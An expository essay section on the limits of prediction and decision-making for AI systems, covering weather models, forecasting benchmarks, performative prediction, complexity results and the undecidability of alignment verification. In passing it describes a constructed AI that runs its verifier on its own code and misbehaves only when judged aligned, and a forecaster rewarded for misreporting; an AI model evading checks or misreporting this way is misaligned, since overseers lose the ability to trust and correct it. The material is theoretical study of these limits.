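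Neither experiment conflicts with the theorems, because a network that only observes planets has no goals to reach and no changes to adapt to. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what actions cause. It gave eleven language models written reports from a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade and fight. The researchers saved a game, then continued it with and without a single change, such as a different amount of money in a treasury. The models had to predict the difference.

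Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance but predicted their size poorly. On the benchmark's scale, an exact prediction scores 1 and a prediction of no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 units and a model predicts 25, the model scores −0.5. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, so they would have done better by always predicting no effect. They also changed their forecasts as much for placebo edits, which had little or no relevant effect, as for real ones.

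The information available wasn't the main obstacle. One of the stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored +0.13 from the same reports when researchers also gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. Chance events in the game limit even a predictor with complete knowledge to about +0.39. The result shows that a model can forecast well and still predict poorly what an intervention will do, though this may not hold in medicine, which models may know far more about than this game.

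### When a mistake is permanent

An agent can learn what its actions cause by trying them. The world-model theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can undo any mistake. This assumption fails when a mistake can't be undone, as with a fatal overdose.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens without it. Their agents receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. This standard is lenient because an agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as is possible from inside the pit.

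The theorem is that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the opportunity to. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. A robot of this kind with the key to a drug cabinet will eventually give a fatal overdose or lose the means to.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it tried some course of action only five times. Some possible environment matches everything it has seen, but there a sixth attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would behave the same way in that environment and miss the reward, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in every environment. So it has to make the sixth attempt, and by the same reasoning every later one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of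 avoiding disaster is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The argument assumes that the real environment offers no way to secure nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't apply to agents with more modest aims. An agent that weighs the likely gain from an experiment against the risk can stop exploring, but it then gives up the guarantee of eventually doing as well as possible in every environment.

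A weaker guarantee is possible when the agent has a mentor. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. When the expected information from watching the mentor, perhaps a human, is high enough, Mentee lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given what it has learned so far. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy is among the policies in Mentee's model, and that rewards in the distant future count for little.

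Exact planning would take too much computation, so they tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps that gave a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of its moves and did better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

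The mentor makes only Mentee's exploration safe. Mentee can still cause a disaster while doing what it believes is best if it generalises badly from what it has seen. A robot that learned from a careful nurse would never give a dangerous dose just to see what happened, but it might give one the nurse had never used if it wrongly expected that dose to help.

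## How far ahead predictions can reach

A robot with a complete set of the causal laws that govern its surroundings could still predict very little, because a forecast also needs a starting state, and nobody can measure one exactly. In a *chaotic* system, small errors in that measurement grow exponentially.

This can happen without any randomness. One example is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Eight steps take 0.3 to 0.8, but they take 0.301 to 0.056. The gap of 0.001 doubles at every step, so before long we can't use the first number to predict where the second will be.

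### The prediction horizon

Suppose the initial error is $\delta_0$ and errors grow at rate $\lambda$, so that after time $t$ the error is $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$. Setting $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives the horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If errors double every 1.5 days, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2/1.5$, or about 0.46 per day. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by $\ln 10/0.46$, or about five days. Extending it by another five days requires measurements a hundred times more precise than the original. This limit applies to any forecaster, human or machine, because the measurements don't contain the missing information.

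This limit applies only to detailed forecasts. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

By this formula, good enough measurements could push the horizon as far out as anyone liked. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may be worse than that, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that we measure everything down to features 500 km across, and that the errors in those features take five days to spoil the forecast for features twice as large. If we measure down to 250 km instead, the errors must first spread from 250 km to 500 km, but this takes only two-thirds as long. Each further halving buys two-thirds of the time that the previous one did, so the horizon can never exceed

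$$5\left(1 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac49 + \dots\right) = 15 \text{ days}.$$

Measuring down to one kilometre would already give 14.7 days. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add about six hours.

Researchers still dispute whether the real atmosphere has such a limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report that extrapolated from one early computer model, in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for error growth, as he later acknowledged. In simulations that include them, the limit is around 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days inside them. All of these figures come from models, and none has been proved for the atmosphere itself.

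### Learned weather models against physics

Weather is the best test of deep learning's foresight, because forecasters have decades of records and can check their predictions every day. A traditional model solves the equations of air flow step by step. A learned model is a network trained on about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead, often 6 or 24, from its current state. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input. It still needs a starting state, which usually comes from a physics-based system that combines observations with an earlier forecast.

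Forecasting centres run an *ensemble* of many forecasts, whose spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with that of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for temperatures over land worldwide in 2022. It also included a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, because forecasters often correct a physics model's output before publishing it. A record here means a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day.

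| | Improvement over raw ECMWF ensemble, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records that occurred per 100 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | – | 39–45% | 148 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 17% | 11–21% | 94–96 |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 25% | 9–17% | 97 |

The score in the first column compares the whole spread of forecasts with the observed temperature. On a score for predicting whether a record would occur, the two learned models beat the raw ensemble by 21% and 24%. They were ahead at every lead time tested, up to five days.

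Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite, that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better. Wessel and colleagues attributed this to the kind of forecast compared. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested learned models that give a single answer and were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them output the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 38°C and tomorrow will bring either 34°C or 40°C with equal probability. The average is 37°C, so such a model never forecasts a record. A single run of a physics model might show 40°C half the time. It would then catch half the records and raise as many false alarms as correct forecasts of a record, but a test limited to days when a record was broken doesn't count the false alarms.

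That explanation is persuasive, so the older finding shouldn't count as evidence of a general weakness in learned models. But the new comparison covers only one year and one kind of extreme, so it doesn't show how well learned models predict storms of unprecedented strength, where other researchers have found failures.

### The missing butterfly

A model can forecast well without having the atmosphere's sensitivity to small errors. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather, a learned model, by starting many forecasts from almost identical states and measuring how fast they diverged. In a physics-based model, tiny differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and the smaller they are, the faster they grow at first. In Pangu-Weather they grew at the same moderate rate whatever their size. Anyone using Pangu-Weather to estimate the value of better measurements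 would therefore conclude that the forecast horizon can be extended indefinitely, as in the simple formula, and would miss the limit that Lorenz described.

A 2026 follow-up by Selz and Craig found the same in models with very different designs. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models built to produce ensembles, with 50 forecasts from each for five days in June and July 2021. In all four, errors spread from small features to large ones over time, as they should. The paper also reports that the models reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM. The other three started with as much spread at small scales as the physics-based ensemble, so that spread had little room to grow.

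Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing error growth to the training data, which leave out small features and fast changes. They tested this on a set of equations by Lorenz in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks with the same design and loss on different data. The networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. When the training data included all the variables at the shortest intervals, errors grew rapidly, much as in the real system, but the forecasts were about seven times worse.

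Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something like a butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison alone is weaker evidence, because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each step adds an error. The experiment with Lorenz's equations is cleaner, because networks given only the slow variables mostly lacked the effect even with the shortest steps.

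A learned model can forecast well partly because it doesn't follow the physics exactly. It has learned the average effect of clouds on large weather systems without tracking any clouds, so it avoids the errors that come with tracking them. This departure from the physics also shows in a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained to run the weather backwards. It reconstructed the past usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a similar network predicting forwards. Calculating backwards with the physical equations fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing erase small differences, and reversing those processes amplifies them.

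The defect currently matters little for everyday forecasting because real measurement errors are large, and large errors grow at similar rates in learned and physics-based models.

### Better starting points

Vonich and Hakim asked how much of a forecast's error comes from its starting state. They used GraphCast, another learned model, and ran gradient descent on its input instead of its parameters. Each step compared the forecast with the weather that actually followed and adjusted the starting state to reduce the difference. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020.

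The squared error of ten-day forecasts fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, the researchers optimised over a 32-day window with more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts met the usual standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and were measurably better than ordinary forecasts for 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim conclude that starting states exist from which forecasts remain good far beyond two weeks. But finding them required knowing how the weather later developed, so nobody can yet use the method to forecast. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, a reduction reached after four days. Much of the gain in GraphCast must therefore have come from starting states that compensated for GraphCast's errors.

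The experiment also can't refute Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim used a version of GraphCast that divides the world into one-degree squares, about 110 km across at the equator, so it contains none of the small features in which Lorenz's errors begin. They limit their findings to large weather systems.

### Forecasting human events

Nobody has equations that predict elections or wars, but people and language models can give probabilities for them. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, the score for that question is $(p-1)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. These scores are averaged over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

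The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. It also rewards knowledge, unlike calibration alone. The perfectly calibrated forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning scores 0.21, while one who always knew what was coming would score 0.

A fair test of forecasting needs questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI system scored 0.108 on already settled questions, against 0.111 for *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, warns that tests on settled questions can leak the answers, either through the model's training data or through web searches that return later articles.

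ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by using only questions about future events. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from data series such as share prices. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, superforecasters were clearly ahead of every language model. The Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a score of 0.117 (lower is better) for a model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for the best model a year later, still 0.017 behind the superforecasters. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

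Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans had made their forecasts in 2024 and the machines had been improving since. The benchmark adjusts for how hard each question is, but the Institute agrees that the comparison gets less reliable over time.

On market questions, some of the accuracy may come from the recent market price that entrants see. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 sets of forecasts, found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and none was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. This comparison is a little unfair, because the price that entrants saw was ten days older and slightly less accurate. But three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying that older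 price. The superforecasters, who also saw prices, and the leading AI system came closest to beating the market.

Metaculus runs a better comparison, in which professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season and the AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of 0 means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, it scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer season, a difference that chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system that summer, down from nine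 in the spring.

The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best human forecasters on questions like these. The spring questions all resolved within about five months, so the results don't show how well people or AI systems can predict events decades away.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people can help cause the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) mentions a candidate whose supporters stay home because a forecaster called victory nearly certain.

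Let $R(p)$ be the probability of the event once people have heard the forecast $p$. The forecast is *self-consistent* if $R(p) = p$. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of falling tonight if the robot forecasts no risk. Nurses check more often when the forecast is higher, which lowers the chance to $R(p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$. If the robot announces 60%, the extra checks reduce the chance to 30%, and the forecast is wrong. If it announces 40%, the chance becomes 40%, so the forecast is self-consistent.

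The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning small changes in the forecast never cause a jump in the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) presents Herbert Simon's graphical proof. The graph of $R$ runs from the left side of a square to the right, and anyone who draws it without lifting the pencil must cross the diagonal, where $R(p) = p$.

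The robot might find this forecast by correcting itself each night. When it announces 60%, falls occur on 30% of such nights, so it next announces 30%, then 45%, then 37.5%, and eventually settles at 40%. If the response to the forecast is stronger, the robot can fail to settle. For example, if $R(p) = 1 - p$, a robot that starts at 60% will alternate between 60% and 40% forever, although 50% would be correct.

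Training the robot for accuracy can also reward it for misreporting. With $R(p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$, the self-consistent forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Announcing 42.5% lowers the true chance to 38.75% and improves the expected score to 0.23875, because an event further from 50% is easier to predict. This gain is tiny, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found errors above 5–10% in many of their simulations. They prove that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, other scoring rules can bring the best report as close to self-consistency as desired. No scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

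Sometimes several forecasts are self-consistent. Suppose a bank charges a high rate when it puts the risk of default at 50% or more and a low rate otherwise, and customers default 60% of the time at the high rate and 20% at the low one. Either forecast, 60% or 20%, would come true. A bank that aims only for accuracy has no reason to choose the one that is better for the customer. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes more generally that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when the predictions shape events, but that those predictions are not always desirable.

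If a robot can answer only "fall" or "no fall", there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a nurse will stay and prevent the fall if the robot predicts one, but will otherwise leave, and the patient will fall. Either prediction would then be false. More data or a better model wouldn't help, because the example already assumes that the robot can predict exactly how the nurse and the patient will behave. The robot could still give a true and useful answer by describing what each action would cause: "He will fall if you leave, and he won't if you stay."

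## The cost of computing consequences, and questions no program can settle

Even a robot that knows exactly what each of its actions would cause still has to find the best one. According to *consequentialism*, the right action is the one with the best outcome. To separate the cost of choosing from the cost of predicting, Stenseke first imagines a machine with a perfect world model, which gives the value of any plan in a single step. The number of plans the machine must compare depends on how freely it can combine its actions:

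| What the robot may do | Plans with 4 actions | Plans with 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 4 | 30 |
| Up to two actions, ignoring order | 10 | 465 |
| Any number, ignoring order | 15 | 1,073,741,823 |
| Any number, in any order | 64 | about $7 \times 10^{32}$ |

The robot has to consider combinations because effects interact. A bath may do a patient good, and so may an open window, but the two together may give him a chill. If effects simply added up, the robot could judge each action separately and do everything that helps. If they can interact in any way, it has to check every combination, because any one it skips might be the best. Real interactions are more orderly, but the best combination can still be hard to find. If only pairs of actions interact, 30 values for the single actions and 435 for the pairs describe all the effects, yet finding the best combination is still NP-hard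 in general.

With 30 actions, a computer that checks a billion plans per second can check them all in about a second. It would need 13 days for 50 actions, 37 years for 60, and 39 billion years for 90.

### Calculating the probabilities

A real robot also has to work out what its actions will cause, and this can take too long even with a correct causal model. A common kind of model, the *Bayesian network*, records which variables directly affect which, and how probable each value is given the variables that affect it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of one complete situation, such as "he drank wine, took the sedative, got up and fell". The probability of a fall is the sum over every situation that includes one. With 30 yes-or-no variables, there are over 500 million such situations.

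The structure of some networks makes this easy. If the variables form a chain, each affecting only the next, the robot can work along it in 29 short steps. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, because a network can encode a logical puzzle called 3-SAT. Coin tosses set some of the variables, and the others check whether the result meets the puzzle's long list of conditions. The probability that it meets them all is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so calculating that probability solves 3-SAT.

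The robot could instead simulate the network 10,000 times and count the falls, which usually gives the probability to within a percentage point. This stops working when the robot has unusual evidence. If a patient has a combination of symptoms that appears in one simulation in a billion, the robot has to throw away almost every simulation because it describes some other patient. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating these probabilities is NP-hard too. They later found a polynomial-time method for networks without extreme probabilities, but, as Stenseke points out, nothing guarantees that the real world meets such conditions. A robot that leaves out rare causes to speed up its calculations may end up with the wrong causal model.

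### Planning with partial information

A robot can't see inside its patients, so it also has to decide what to find out. The standard model of this problem is the *partially observable Markov decision process*. The world has a hidden state, and each action changes the state with known probabilities and produces a clue and a reward. A plan must specify what to do after every possible sequence of clues. If each action produces one of two clues, such as a normal or a raised temperature, a plan for ten actions must specify 1,023 decisions. With three possible actions for each decision, there are $3^{1023}$ plans, a number with 489 digits.

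A good planning method doesn't have to list every possibility, but the problem can still be hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a fixed number of steps is *PSPACE-complete* when the planner can only partly observe the state of the world. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Problems solvable this way include everything in NP and probably more, so planning of this kind might be intractable even if P = NP.

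Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 2003 that the problem is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. A program could in principle compare every plan of any fixed length. But if no plan of up to a million steps cures the patient with probability above 90%, a longer one still might, and no program can always determine when to stop searching.

The robot can avoid this by giving later rewards less weight. Suppose each reward is at most 1 and counts for 1% less with every step of delay. The total can then reach 100, but everything after the first 917 steps adds at most 0.01, so planning 917 steps ahead is good enough. But the robot then almost ignores the distant future. A death 2,000 steps away has about two billionths of the weight of a death now.

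### What an approximation gives up

Some problems, such as Subset Sum, become easy if a nearly optimal plan is good enough, but others stay hard. Suppose some pairs of treatments are dangerous together, and the robot wants the largest set of treatments with no such pair. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a set even a thousandth as large as the largest one.

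Stenseke gives another example, a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where a child nobody is watching may get into mischief. A hospital ward at night is similar. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that for problems of this form, even deciding whether the best possible reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard. Unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved efficiently, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best reward. These are worst-case results, and real wards manage on most nights without solving such problems.

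A guarantee about the total benefit may also fail to protect each individual. If 100 patients could each benefit equally, a plan that ignores one of them can still achieve 99% of the best total.

Stenseke concludes that consequentialism may work better as an ideal than as a way of making decisions. Many consequentialists would agree, and Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered the best outcome as a standard for judging actions rather than a procedure for choosing them. Read this way, the theory can be correct even if nobody has the time or computing power to calculate what it requires.

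### A trolley problem about software

When the number of steps is fixed, a program with enough time can always find the best plan. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a choice between two options that a program could not settle even with unlimited time.

In the first version, a runaway trolley is heading for some children, and a bystander could divert it towards some workers. Neither choice is good. In the next two versions, one choice is clearly right, but the bystander lacks the information to recognise it. In one of them, a villain is pulling a lever to send the trolley into the workers, and the bystander could stop her only by shooting her. Shooting her would be needless because the lever has rusted and won't move, but the bystander doesn't know that.

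In the last version, the villain claims to have reformed. She has written the software for an automatic switch and hands over the complete source code. A robot must detain her if any sequence of signals would make the software direct a trolley at the workers, and release her otherwise.

No robot can always tell whether the villain's software is dangerous. For any program $B$ and input $y$, the villain could write software that, after receiving $n$ signals, runs $B$ on $y$ for $n$ steps. If $B$ has stopped by then, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise, it chooses the safe track. The software is therefore dangerous exactly when $B$ eventually stops on $y$. A robot that could judge every such program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

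The software never gets stuck, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of signals, so knowing that the code is fast doesn't help the robot. Testing longer and longer sequences of signals will eventually expose any dangerous program. But if the program is harmless, the tests never end, and an innocent engineer stays in custody.

The argument assumes that the switch can receive an unlimited number of signals. If someone will replace the switch before it has received a million, a million tests are enough for the software in the proof, because its behavior depends only on the number of signals. Software that reacts to their content might need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ tests, which is impossible in practice, but the problem is still decidable. Englert and colleagues accept that the bad cases may be rare and artificial, though they point out that even defining a typical program is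 hard.

They recommend that makers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. They also fear that governments will use the theorem to excuse crimes by autonomous weapons as provably unavoidable. That would be a bad excuse, because the theorem doesn't show that any particular crime was unavoidable.

### Rice's theorem and alignment

Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in 1953. *Rice's theorem* covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. No program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

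A test for whether a program gives an acceptable answer to every question would solve the halting problem. Suppose $G$ is a program that gives acceptable answers to every question. From any program $B$ and input $y$, we can write a new program that first runs $B$ on $y$, whatever the question, and then answers as $G$ would. The new program has the property if $B$ stops, because it then gives the same answers as $G$, and lacks it if $B$ runs forever, because it then never answers. Testing the new program would therefore show whether $B$ stops. Some properties, such as "never gives a harmful answer", hold for a program that never answers. The same argument works for them with a $G$ that lacks the property.

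Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this to *alignment*, the question of whether an AI system does what people want. They assume that a program already exists that correctly labels any answer acceptable or unacceptable. Even then, no verifier can determine for every AI system whether all its answers are acceptable. For any given verifier, they also describe a system that it would misclassify. The system runs the verifier on its own code, then gives an unacceptable answer to some input if the verdict is "aligned" and only acceptable answers if the verdict is "misaligned".

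An ordinary network always finishes because it has a fixed number of layers. If its input has a fixed length of $L$ bits, a verifier could try all $2^L$ inputs, so alignment is decidable for such a network. But it is also intractable, since a text of 125 letters takes up about 1,000 bits, which makes about $2^{1000}$ inputs to try. Running a language model in a loop as an agent removes the guarantee that it finishes, and Melo and colleagues suggest restoring that guarantee by limiting the number of steps.

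Their paper appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. The title is an overstatement, because the villain's switch software always halts and the question about it is still undecidable. Halting removes the undecidability only if the input length is also limited.

### Fox's objection

Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend on a program's outputs alone. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the traits people want from machines probably depend on more than outputs. Two programs can give identical answers, one in a second and the other in a year. If a school bus is about to hit a cyclist, a program that takes a year to choose a direction isn't a moral driver, even if its eventual choice is perfect. A program that must keep a secret might write it in memory,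 where someone could read it, and erase it before answering, so its output wouldn't reveal the exposure. Fox directs this objection at Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), who argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine will harm people.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't cover these traits. Some traits it doesn't cover are easy to check, such as whether a Turing machine has 100 internal states. But Fox also proves that a trait the theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable. For example, Englert and colleagues' argument shows that no program can decide whether a machine "never directs a trolley at the workers, and always answers within a time proportional to the number of signals", even though the time limit puts this trait outside Rice's theorem. Requiring a moral machine to be fast therefore doesn't remove the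 difficulty.

### Building only what can be verified

Nobody has to judge arbitrary programs, because designers can choose what to build. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that we "would be toast" if our task were to control whatever intelligent machine we were given. Melo and colleagues propose that designers start with components they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that keep the proof valid.

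Their simplest design puts the judge inside the system, where it checks each answer before anyone sees it and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless stock reply. This works for any model that always finishes, but the judge still has to recognise harm correctly.

A verifier can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know" and certifying only programs it can prove safe. It will then fail to certify some safe programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system can be safe even if no proof of its safety exists in a given formal system. The trolley switch gives a simpler argument. If every harmless switch program had a proof that it was harmless, the robot could search through all possible proofs while also testing longer and longer sequences of signals. It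 would eventually find either a proof or a sequence that causes harm, so it could judge every program, which is impossible. Some harmless programs therefore have no proof. This matters little if an engineer can write another program that does the same job and can be proved harmless.

Trained networks are harder to verify because nobody wrote them with a proof in mind. Agarwal (2026) proves in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that no verification procedure can simultaneously avoid certifying misaligned systems, cover every possible input, and run in polynomial time, though any two are possible together. The result can't apply to a verifier that is allowed to answer "don't know", because a verifier that never certified anything would never be wrong.

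Small networks can already cause trouble. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a network with at most four units in each layer, which turns four numbers into four new ones and then takes those as its next input. The question is whether any starting point in a given region leads to a forbidden region. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of rounds:

- If the limit is no larger than the length of the problem's description, the question is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and itself in NP.
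- If the description gives the limit in ordinary digits, 20 digits can allow almost $10^{20}$ rounds. No polynomial-time method can then answer every case, even if P = NP.
- With no limit, the question is undecidable.

The undecidability proof encodes a Turing machine's whole memory in the digits of the network's numbers, so it needs unlimited precision, which no real chip has.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites many such results as evidence against a general way to certify alignment, but adds that they are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. One of the listed problems, checking a design against rules about the order of events, is PSPACE-complete, yet chip makers do it routinely and can simplify a design until the check succeeds. Similar progress with AI depends on the kind of network. According to *Transformers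 are Inherently Succinct* (2025), practical tools for verifying simple feed-forward networks have improved substantially over the last decade, but transformers are still largely out of reach.

### Predicting one's own choice

A nurse who supervises a robot will want to know what it will do. The robot can't always predict this, even with a perfect model of itself, because announcing a prediction can make it false. For example, a nurse may prevent a fall that the robot has forecast. The robot's own program can also falsify its predictions, since it might make the robot turn left whenever it has announced a right turn, and vice versa.

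This is an extreme example, but the same argument rules out any general method of prediction. Suppose a program could predict, in at most $T$ steps, which way any machine will turn. We could build a robot that runs this program on its own code and then turns the other way. The prediction would be wrong, and the robot would need only slightly more than $T$ steps to choose. So no program can predict within $T$ steps what every machine will do in slightly more than $T$ steps. Unlike the halting problem, this limit applies even to machines that always finish. An observer with a faster computer could run the robot's code and see the result in advance, but the robot has no general way to know its decision before making it.

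*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a limit that doesn't depend on computing power. An *inference device* is anything that someone can set up in different ways and that ends with a "yes" or a "no", such as a computer, or a scientist reading an instrument. It can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" For every device, there is something it can't infer. The proof is to ask the device, "Will your answer be no?" Answering "yes" is wrong because the answer wasn't "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it was.

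Wolpert shows that a question about the outside world can have the same effect. In a universe with completely predictable laws, the possible states at noon in which the device's display shows "yes" will develop into a definite set of states by one o'clock. Suppose the device has to show at noon whether the universe will be outside that set at one. If it shows "yes", the universe will be inside the set. If it shows "no", the universe will be outside, provided that different states never develop into the same one. The device is wrong either way, even if it has unlimited computing power, the universe isn't chaotic, and someone has programmed the correct answer into it. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, the mathematician Laplace was wrong to think that complete knowledge of the present would let someone predict the future without error.

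The sense is limited because Wolpert also proves that for anything with at least two possible values, there is a device that can infer it. Another machine might therefore predict what the robot can't. But two machines can't always predict each other. If the first tries to copy the second's choice while the second tries to do the opposite of the first's, at least one must predict wrongly. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a general theorem of this kind for a more demanding form of inference, in which a device must work out another's answers whatever the other's setup.

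In everyday work, a robot can usually avoid the problem by deciding first, announcing its decision, and then keeping to it. But if it keeps to every announcement, it can't change its plan when a patient suddenly gets worse.

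## Why models trained on true text still state falsehoods

Language models get people's birthdays wrong, even though stating a birthday takes almost no computation and the question is decidable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

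Training text contains errors, and models repeat some of them. But a model trained on error-free text would still get some birthdays wrong. Some birthdays appear in the text thousands of times, some appear once, perhaps in an obituary, and most never appear. A base model has to continue "She was born on" even if the text never gives her birthday. In that case, it can learn that a date comes next, but not which date.

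### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose a source produces statements independently at random, and the first $n$ of them become the training text. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next statement does not appear in the training text. Alan Turing estimated it as the share of training statements that appear exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953.

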